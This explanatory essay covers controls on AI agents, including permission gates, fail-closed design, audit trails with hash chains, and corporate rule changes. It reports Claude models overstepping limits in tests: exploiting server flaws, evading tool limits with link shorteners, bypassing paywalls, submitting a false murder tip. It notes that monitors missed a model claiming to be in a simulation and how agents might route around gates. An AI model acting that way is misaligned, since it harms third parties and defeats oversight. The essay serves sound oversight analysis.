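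Writing a new policy for each task takes much longer. In the longer tasks, Sapien took an average of 148 seconds to write one, and the whole task took 679 seconds, compared with 548 without a policy. The agent recovered some of the time because the policy guided it towards the expected steps.

False alarms are often a greater problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that a team facing so many interruptions may bypass the gate or approve everything mechanically, and they recommend tracking how many needless reviews the rules cause. In the 150 scenarios, the remedy would have been to make the rules for low-risk actions more precise and leave the prohibitions unchanged.

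An agent can sometimes find a permitted way to finish its task after a denial. In Sapien's longer tasks, the agent resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. In the short tasks, only 31% of denials led to a permitted action, because the blocked step was often the whole purpose of the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small fixed checks before each action could even raise the number of completed tasks, because they prevented silent database errors that the agent could not have recovered from.

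Missing context causes errors in both directions. If the consent register is out of date, the rule holds some permitted emails and releases some forbidden ones. Anthropic deliberately accepted a similar weakness by withholding the agent's search results from its judging model, because including them would expose the model to hidden instructions. Without those results, the model cannot check whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

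Rules also go out of date. If the company adds a chat service next spring, the consent rule will not cover it, because it applies only to email. The gate will still check every email, so nothing will appear to be wrong. The bank's deposit gate failed in this way. A company can reduce the risk by blocking every new tool until somebody has written a rule for it, and by treating frequent reviews of unknown actions as a sign that rules are missing.

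Changing a rule is also risky. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule without enforcing it, to see which real actions it would have blocked. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest comparing the old and new rules on a fixed set of cases before the change. For the support desk, this might show that a small correction to the consent rule would release 200 messages that the old version had held.

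Gates are better at catching mistakes than at stopping an agent that deliberately works around them. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan around the gate, and they call this assumption fragile. An agent with a long memory and a goal that conflicts with the rules might learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable. Rules about sequences of actions make this harder, but they cover only the sequences their writers anticipated. Narrow permissions still help because they limit what any sequence can achieve.

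### When the gate itself fails

A gate is software, so it will sometimes crash, lose its connection or take too long to respond. The company has to decide in advance whether the gate will then fail closed, blocking every action until it works again, or fail open, letting actions through unchecked.

Failing open, which means letting actions through when the gate malfunctions, could violate the company's promise to customers, which has no exception for technical faults. It would also let an attacker who could overload the gate switch it off. Teams still have a reason to prefer it, because a broken gate then causes no complaints. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default wherever regulation requires the company to guarantee compliance. They add that the company then needs a backup system and constant monitoring, because one fault could stop all its agents at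 once. Microsoft's specification also has the gate fail closed when it cannot process a rule, a piece of evidence or a decision.

Partial failures are easier to overlook. The gate may be running normally while the consent register does not respond. If the rule blocks an email only when the register returns a refusal, the gate will send the email when it gets no response. The pseudocode above avoids this by requiring a valid entry before it releases the message. The support team can test this before launch by disconnecting the register and trying to send an invoice to a test address.

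A gate also needs a limit on repeated denials, because an agent that keeps trying may eventually propose something the gate wrongly allows. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in one session and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the session.

Failing closed is sometimes unsafe. When the support desk's gate breaks down, emails can wait in a queue for an hour, and the worst result is usually an annoyed customer. But if the care robot's gate crashes while the user lies unconscious on the floor, the user could die because the call for help is blocked. The makers of such a robot should let emergency calls through when the gate fails and block everything else.

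## What can an audit trail prove, and who acts on it?

If the care robot's gate crashes and an emergency call goes out unchecked, somebody should find out afterwards why the gate crashed and whether the user needed help. That requires an audit trail, and most automatic computer logs are inadequate for this purpose.

Suppose the support desk's gate holds an email with twelve of Ms Tan's invoices, and the deputy privacy officer releases it. Three months later, Ms Tan complains that she never agreed. The mail server's technical log records the email only as "10:03:12, message 101, delivered, 212 ms". Engineers keep such logs to find faults such as slow delivery, but this line can't show whether the company kept its promise. The record needs seven items to show that.

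| Item | Entry for message 101 |
|---|---|
| Action | Email twelve invoices to an outside address |
| Inputs | The accountant's request, the invoice numbers, and the consent register's answer at 9:14 ("no entry") |
| Rule and version | Consent rule, version 7 |
| Decision | Hold |
| Who was responsible | The support agent proposed the email, and the deputy privacy officer decided |
| Override | Released at 10:02 because "customer confirmed by phone" |
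| Outcome | Delivered at 10:03 |

The entry has to include what the register showed at the time, because the register may change before Ms Tan complains. It also needs the rule's version number, because if the company tightened the rule in April, an auditor should not judge a March email by the April text. With this entry, the auditor knows whom to ask about the phone call.

### Five questions for an auditor

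In *Auditable Agents* (April 2026), Nian, Yuan and colleagues start from almost the same case. An agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. They argue that nobody can hold such a system to account unless the evidence answers five questions, which they call the dimensions of auditability.

- Action recoverability: what did the agent do? A log that shows a database request but not what the agent asked for, or what came back, covers the action without making it recoverable.
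- Lifecycle coverage: in what context did it act? Perhaps a check blocked the agent's first email, and a person approved a reworded one. If the log omits the first attempt, the auditor can't tell an ordinary approval from a way around the check.
- Policy checkability: does the record contain enough to decide whether the agent complied?
- Responsibility attribution: which people, agents and tools caused the action? One agent may have delegated the task to another, which then used a third company's software.
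- Evidence integrity: could someone have altered the record without anyone noticing?

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the support desk records 5,700 of the agent's 6,000 daily actions, it covers 95% of them. But if each entry holds only four of the seven items in the table, the auditor has 57% of those items for any recorded action.

An audit of whether an agent followed a rule can end in three ways: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a certain fact and no relevant entry contains that fact, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the company logs. A support desk that stores every email but never the register's answer will be unable to resolve any complaint like Ms Tan's. The company should therefore list the facts that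 each rule depends on before it decides what to log.

The framework covers only rules that software can check, so it can't yet handle a rule such as "don't disclose information that could identify the customer". Nian and colleagues also don't say what score on each dimension is good enough.

### Recording now or reconstructing later

A system can keep good records without a noticeable slowdown, although delay is a common excuse for thin ones. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a gate that some of them built, which also writes a protected record of each decision. Across 1,000 consecutive actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were under about 23 milliseconds. Users would not notice this, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

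Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless actions (1.2%). The attacks were hand-picked, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than the timing. The records identified the program that carried out an action, but not always the chain of agents that led to it.

Reconstructing events without logs works much less well. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent's identifier, only 21–24% of its agent-level attributions were correct, compared with at most 4% for rival methods. Even perfect attribution would not show whether sending the text broke a rule.

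The researchers also cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. They infer that such projects are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan did not examine the records. All three pieces of evidence come from the researchers' own tools, and nobody has yet used those tools to run a complete audit of a working system.

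### A chain of three entries

A team that broke a rule has a reason to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits visible because each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it.

In a toy example, message 102 is on hold, and the product manager releases it without authority. Each entry gets a code: the message number, followed by 1 for "held", 2 for "released by the privacy officer", 3 for "released by the product manager" or 4 for "sent". The entry's fingerprint is the remainder when the code plus seven times the previous fingerprint is divided by 97.

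| Entry | Code | Previous fingerprint | Sum | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate holds the message | 1021 | 0 | 1021 | 51 |
| Product manager releases it | 1023 | 51 | 1023 + 357 = 1380 | 22 |
| Mail server sends it | 1024 | 22 | 1024 + 154 = 1178 | 14 |

Now the product manager changes the middle entry to 1022, so that the privacy officer seems to have released the message. The fingerprint of that entry becomes 21, but the last entry still contains 22, so an auditor who repeats the sums will notice the mismatch. The auditor would also notice if the manager deleted the middle entry, because the last entry contains 22 and the entry now before it has the fingerprint 51.

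A more careful forger would recalculate everything after the change. The last fingerprint would then be 7 instead of 14, and the chain would be consistent again. Only somebody who kept a copy of the original 14 could expose the forgery. They would also need that copy to notice if someone deleted the last entry, since the first two would still fit together. The company should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to people outside the team, such as internal audit, or have the entries signed with a digital key that the team doesn't hold. Aegis signs its entries, a method that Nian and colleagues rank as the strongest protection.

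With only 97 possible fingerprints, a forger could easily find a false entry with the right fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, designed to make it infeasible to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

But if the agent also pastes an invoice into a web form that doesn't pass through the gate, the record gets no new entry, the fingerprints are still 51, 22 and 14, and every check succeeds. A hash chain protects what is in the record but can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. To find one, the auditor needs a separate source, such as the network's count of outgoing connections. The chain also doesn't make an entry true, so if the deputy officer invented the phone call with Ms Tan, the chain preserves that false entry unchanged.

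### Who reads the record?

An audit trail is useful only if someone reads it and can act on a breach. At 6,000 actions a day, nobody can read everything, and a random sample of 200 messages a month would usually miss a rare breach. It makes more sense to read every override and every message sent during a fault, plus a smaller random sample of the rest.

Larger companies need software to do most of the reading. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The company had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did. In August, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned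 about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At a minute each, reading those would have taken one person more than 75 working years. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

A transcript is good evidence of what a model did and wrote, but poor evidence of why. Anthropic tested newer monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, on the old incidents. They would have missed the most worrying one because the model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this as true. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake, and later wrote that they should not have relied on the models' statements about their beliefs.

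Searching old records also comes too late to prevent the actions they record. An alert shortens the delay, especially when it also stops the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it flags an action, it blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person.

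Internal audits cover more than alerts do. The usual starting point for auditing AI is a method that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors proposed in 2020, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Its five stages are scoping the audit, mapping the people involved, collecting documents, testing the system, and reflecting on the results. The method was designed for use before release. Nian and colleagues credit it with making clear who is responsible for what, but note that it doesn't protect the evidence from tampering or track what an agent does once it is running. An auditor of the support agent would therefore also need the gate's records.

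As the third line of defence, internal auditors can take a finding to the board, but months can pass before anyone acts on it. The company can avoid this delay by deciding the consequence in advance. For example, if the auditor finds one invoice sent without consent, the agent could lose its email access until someone outside the support team has confirmed the repair.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

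Anthropic had a record of one serious mistake for ten weeks before anyone noticed it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact.

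Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes, citing the company's report, that the page contained no description of the killer.

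Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, in what Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes as Anthropic's own test logs. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so reading the logs sooner would have shortened the delay far more than reporting faster. Luckily for Anthropic, the police system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators, but Anthropic's controls played no part in that.

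The evidence of what happened is strong. Anthropic knew the exact words of the tip and the instructions it had given the model, and the police had a separate record of the tip. It is harder to say whether the model broke its instructions. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. A false lead in a murder case could well count as destructive, but a model or a monitor might not classify it that way. More logging would not settle this, because the rule's wording is ambiguous.

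The classifier that Anthropic described in August might not have helped, because it looks for unexpected internet access and this test used the web on purpose. An alert on every submitted form would have caught the tip within seconds.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a much stronger correction than adding "don't submit forms" to the instructions. It also makes the tests less like real use, so there will be pressure to reverse it. "Reliably" therefore needs a number, such as the share of planted violations that the monitors must catch. The shutdown covers only evaluations, although the report also concerns the company's everyday internal use of Claude.

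### How much to keep, and for how long

Anthropic could investigate the tip because it still had the transcript after 72 days. A company that deleted its records after 60 days would have found nothing. The January break-in came to light only in August. Both cases are reasons to keep all records for a long time.

A full record of the support agent's work would create a privacy risk for customers, because it would include every invoice the agent opened and everything people wrote to it. The company would have a second copy of the data it had promised to protect, which auditors could read and thieves could steal. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed audit records can conflict with privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, which limit how much personal data an organisation may keep. They suggest recording selectively, blacking out or encrypting sensitive parts, and storing hashes of the data instead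 of the data itself, but they haven't established which of these would leave enough information for an audit.

The support desk's entry for message 101 needs only the invoice numbers and a fingerprint of the attached file. If Ms Tan disputes what the accountant received, the auditor can calculate the fingerprint of the original invoices and compare it with the one in the entry. The company can also delete a customer's files later without breaking the chain, although nobody can then repeat the comparison. A fingerprint doesn't hide a short value such as a six-digit account number unless the calculation includes a secret key, because anyone can calculate the fingerprints of all million possible numbers and look for a match.

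Fingerprints are no use for judging what the agent wrote in its own words, such as a remark that Ms Tan's bill doubled in March, so somebody has to keep the text. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full text of ordinary messages for a few months, and longer if the gate held the message, a person overrode the gate or a customer complained. The company should also record who reads the log.

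### Letting outsiders in

Staff who read their own company's records may still hesitate to report what they find. In the autumn of 2026 two leading AI companies, beginning with Anthropic, gave outsiders unusually close access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outside evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company can still require them to remove some sensitive details.

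OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine a large training run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

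These terms are narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet the pledge. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. However, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that weakens Apollo's conclusions.

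Some evidence already suggests that outside access makes a difference. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was gathering transcripts for METR. METR has also compared one of Anthropic's public statements with the private version behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Brinsa objects that the public got this verdict without the evidence for it.

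The scope of an evaluator's access matters as much as its right to publish. Like an auditor with a perfect hash chain, an evaluator limited to an agreed set of records can't see what lies outside them. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period in which the incidents occurred, and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. This could help METR find incidents that Anthropic missed. METR can report any it finds to the company and the public, but Anthropic will still decide what to change.

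## What stops a company from waiving or rewriting its own rules?

A company that decides what to change after a failure can change the rule it broke. A company can get around a control in four ways, and each needs its own safeguard.

| Way around the control | At the support desk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised override | The deputy privacy officer releases a held email | Two people must approve, and their approval expires |
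| Unauthorised change | An engineer edits the consent rule at night | Change control: the system runs only versions that a second person has approved |
| Formal amendment | Management deletes the consent pledge | Advance notice, and consent from somebody outside management |
| Customer's use | A firm that licenses the agent removes the gate | Contract terms backed by technical limits |

### Exceptions with an end date

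The deputy privacy officer, acting alone, released Ms Tan's invoices because of a phone call that nobody else had heard. If the gate had required a second approver from outside the support desk, that person could have phoned Ms Tan. A reviewer needs evidence and the freedom to refuse, so the deputy's own assistant would be a poor choice.

An end date matters most for exceptions that cover many cases. Suppose the company lets the agent use consent entries older than twelve months during tax season. Without an end date, the exception will probably still apply in autumn, when nobody remembers the reason for it. If it expires on 30 April, the gate automatically applies the twelve-month limit again, and anyone who wants an extension has to ask for one. An exception renewed five times is really a new rule and should go through the amendment procedure.

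Anthropic (2026) describes a similar scheme for access to model weights in its log of safety policy changes. Staff would have to give a justification and get an employee's approval, and would then receive temporary access with as few permissions as possible. Anthropic published this in October 2024 as a non-binding plan, so it doesn't show whether the design works.

The company has a comparable rule for much larger decisions. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the risks of its models are acceptable. If they want to go ahead largely because competitors' models pose similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the directors, must both approve the risk report.

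### The altered Grok prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, circumventing the company's review process for prompts. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies. xAI did not disclose who made the change.

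xAI thus had a written policy and a review procedure, and neither stopped the edit. The review had the same weakness as the support agent's "check consent" tool, since somebody could change the running system without going through it.

According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed, and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. Only the checks would prevent another unauthorized edit. Publishing the prompts is of limited help because readers have to trust that the published text is the one Grok is using.

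There is little public evidence on whether these controls held. As The Decoder (2025) pointed out, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, so whatever it did after that incident didn't prevent the one in May. In July a task force of American lawmakers wrote to the company about antisemitic output from Grok and asked about the promise it had made in May: "What checks and measures did xAI enact?" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Two months after the promise, lawmakers who were following the matter evidently still didn't know what xAI had done to keep it.

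Change control ensures that a second person has approved each change, but that person can approve a bad one, so more antisemitic output wouldn't prove that the new checks had failed. To judge whether the company kept its promise, an outsider would need the approval record for the prompt running at the time.

A stronger version would let only the release system change the live prompt, and the release system would reject any text without a reviewer's digital signature. A separate program could compare the fingerprints of the live and approved prompts every minute and restore the approved text if they differ, so an unauthorized edit would last about a minute at most. The people who administer these two programs could still bypass the controls, so they should not also write the prompts.

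### Google and Anthropic rewrite their pledges

A company that can delete a pledge doesn't need to evade a review to get rid of it. On 4 February 2025, Google deleted a list of AI applications it had pledged not to pursue. It had published the list in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract that it also let lapse. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list included weapons, anything else mainly meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms.

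The new principles contain no such list. Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with user goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote in a blog post that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. They also described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead (quoted in The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes*, 2025).

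In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC called the replacement vague and said that Google had broken its promise. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter that the blog post never mentioned the removal. The criticism about vagueness is hard to answer, because two people could usually agree on whether a product's main purpose was to injure people but could argue at length about whether its oversight was "appropriate". Google's reasons also don't show that the old rule was faulty. If democracies should lead in AI, that may be a reason to build weapons for them. But in that case Google had changed its mind about what it was willing to do, and its customers and staff could reasonably expect it to say so openly.

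Anthropic made its change on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally.

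Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured growth and competitiveness. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. A RAND report had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

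Anthropic's underlying argument was that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on what its competitors do. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is as good as theirs. Neither condition would apply in a close race with one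 careless competitor, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either does.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, brought the criticism to a wider public in November 2026. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and says the company uses its safety branding to court investors and "has quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, and numbered more than 1,000 within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).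 Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers cited the pause commitments dropped in February.

Anthropic announced the February change openly, with a long explanation of what had gone wrong. It made some smaller changes more quietly. On 14 May 2025, it amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It logged the change publicly and argued that insiders mattered little to the risks in question. But it first activated that level of safeguards later that month, so it narrowed the standard just before relying on it.

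A stronger criticism is that the pledge failed when it was needed. People valued the promise to pause because it would hold when pausing was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it after seeing that the next levels might require a very long pause. Withdrawing the promise openly was better than keeping one the company didn't expect to honour, since outsiders can now plan for a company that may not stop. But people who had relied on the earlier version, such as employees who joined because of it, had no say in the change.

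### What a supplier can see, refuse and switch off

A company can keep its rules unchanged and still lose control of how a customer uses its technology. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

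Smith said that Microsoft's review examined only the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content, which included the stored calls (Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*). Cloud companies have good reason not to look at customers' files, because customers trust them with medical records and trade secrets. But because Microsoft did not look, it depended on journalists to discover the breach.

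The unit had apparently moved the data before Microsoft acted. The Guardian's sources, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said that the calls had been in a Dutch data centre and seemed to have been moved out of the country within days of the article. The unit reportedly planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft enforced its own rule, but probably didn't end the surveillance. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to go further and suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies.

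The Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, objected to the company's rule itself, which restricted military use of its Claude models, mainly for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon argued, among other things, that Anthropic might sabotage its systems. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who leads Anthropic's public-sector business, testified that this was impossible because Claude ran on an isolated network. He said Anthropic had no remote access to it, no kill switch, and no way to update the model without the Pentagon's knowledge and action.

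That testimony helped Anthropic in court, but it also shows how little the company could do to enforce its restrictions once it had delivered the model.

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| What could the supplier see? | Its own business records, not the stored calls | Nothing remotely, according to its testimony |
| What could it refuse? | Service that breached its terms | Contract terms without its restrictions |
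| What could it switch off? | Subscriptions, after the data had apparently moved | Nothing remotely, according to its testimony |

In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label and found that Anthropic's "forthright insistence on usage restrictions" gave no legitimate basis for expecting sabotage (SiliconANGLE (2026)). In August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Fortune (2026)). Neither ruling obliged the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. MeriTalk reported that by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, and that an appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions on the company in a separate case. Anthropic kept its rule but lost a major customer. Whether the military does what the rule prohibited now depends on its other suppliers.

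A contract term is therefore much more effective if the product helps to enforce it. Suppose the company with the support desk licenses its agent to other firms and requires them to check for consent. If the company runs the gate itself, a client can't send an email without the check. If clients run the gate on their own computers, the company could make the licence expire every month unless the client reports how many held emails it released, without revealing their contents. If a client releases 90% of them, the company should ask why. A client on an isolated network can't send these reports, so the company has to build its restrictions into the product before delivery, and the client may find a way to remove them.

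### Can a company bind itself?

Sceptics argue that a promise restrains somebody only if it takes away an option, and a company that can withdraw its promise at any time still has every option it had before. On this view, the company will withdraw the promise when it becomes hard to keep, and would probably have behaved well without it while it was easy to keep.

Some invented numbers show where this argument is strong. Suppose that breaking a pledge would earn a company €10 million, but that customers would find out and take away €15 million of business. The company keeps the pledge. Now suppose that it could first delete the pledge in a blog post that few people read, and lose only €2 million. It will delete the pledge and come out €8 million ahead. A company that cares only about money keeps a promise as long as

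gain from the forbidden act < the smaller of (cost of breaking the promise, cost of amending it).

The sceptic is right if amending costs nothing. Reputation, contracts and entrenched governance are all ways of making it cost something.

Reputation has a mixed record of holding companies to their rules. Nine months after dropping its pause commitments, and one day after the critics' statement, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock market launch ever, so investors evidently did not punish it much. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, which matters to a company that depends on scarce researchers.

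On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to help develop better ones. Amodei wants a mandatory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

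Anthropic paused although it had no general duty to, which someone who accepted the sceptical argument would not expect. It may have acted from conviction, to answer its critics, or both. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so the delay may have cost it less than it seems, although rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating at the same time. Because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic will also decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to start training.

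A contract gives someone else the right to object. If the privacy pledge is part of Ms Tan's contract, the company can't drop it without her agreement, unless the contract, like many, lets the company change the terms. But contracts mostly protect the people who sign them. The Palestinians whose calls were stored on Azure had no contract with Microsoft. Some laws, discussed below, also hold AI companies to the safety frameworks they publish.

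Entrenched governance means giving a veto over rule changes to people whom management can't easily replace. Anthropic's Trust looks like such a body, but it has only a limited role in amending the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the July 2026 version, the chief executive and the safety officer propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, but may do so on the day it takes effect. An April amendment gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

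Under version 3.0, the company needs the Trust's approval before it can justify a risky decision by pointing to its competitors. But if the board can amend the policy after only consulting the Trust, it can also amend the clause that requires the Trust's approval. The Trust's main defence is that it elects most of the directors, so it could replace a board that ignored it. That power is a deterrent if the trustees are willing to use it, but a new board might take office only after the model is on the market. Requiring the Trust's consent to any change that weakens the policy would close this loophole.

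### When the rule is wrong

No company should make its rules impossible to change, because some of them will turn out to be harmful. The care robot's first rule prohibited it from calling help for an unconscious person. If the company had been unable to change that rule, it would have stayed in force after everyone had seen the mistake.

Anthropic's early policy provides a much milder example. It required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It gave the plausible explanation that the short interval had forced teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. But when a company loosens a rule it has just broken, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether it is correcting a bad rule or escaping an inconvenient one.

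A company can make them easier to tell apart by treating changes that tighten a rule differently from changes that loosen it. At the support desk, a change that only makes the gate hold more emails could take effect the same day if the privacy officer agrees. A change that releases emails the old rule would have held could require 60 days' public notice and the consent of someone management can't dismiss. The company can find out which kind of change it is by running the old and new rules on last month's emails. Any product release already awaiting a decision should stay under the old rule, so a team can't rewrite a test that its product has just failed.

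Sixty days is too long to wait when a rule is endangering somebody, so the robot's maker could use an override instead. Two people could suspend the ban on emergency calls immediately, for 60 days, and publish the proposed correction the next day. If nobody with the power to approve the correction does so before the suspension ends, the old rule returns. This gives the maker a strong reason to get the correction right and explain it well.

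## What do regulators require of these controls?

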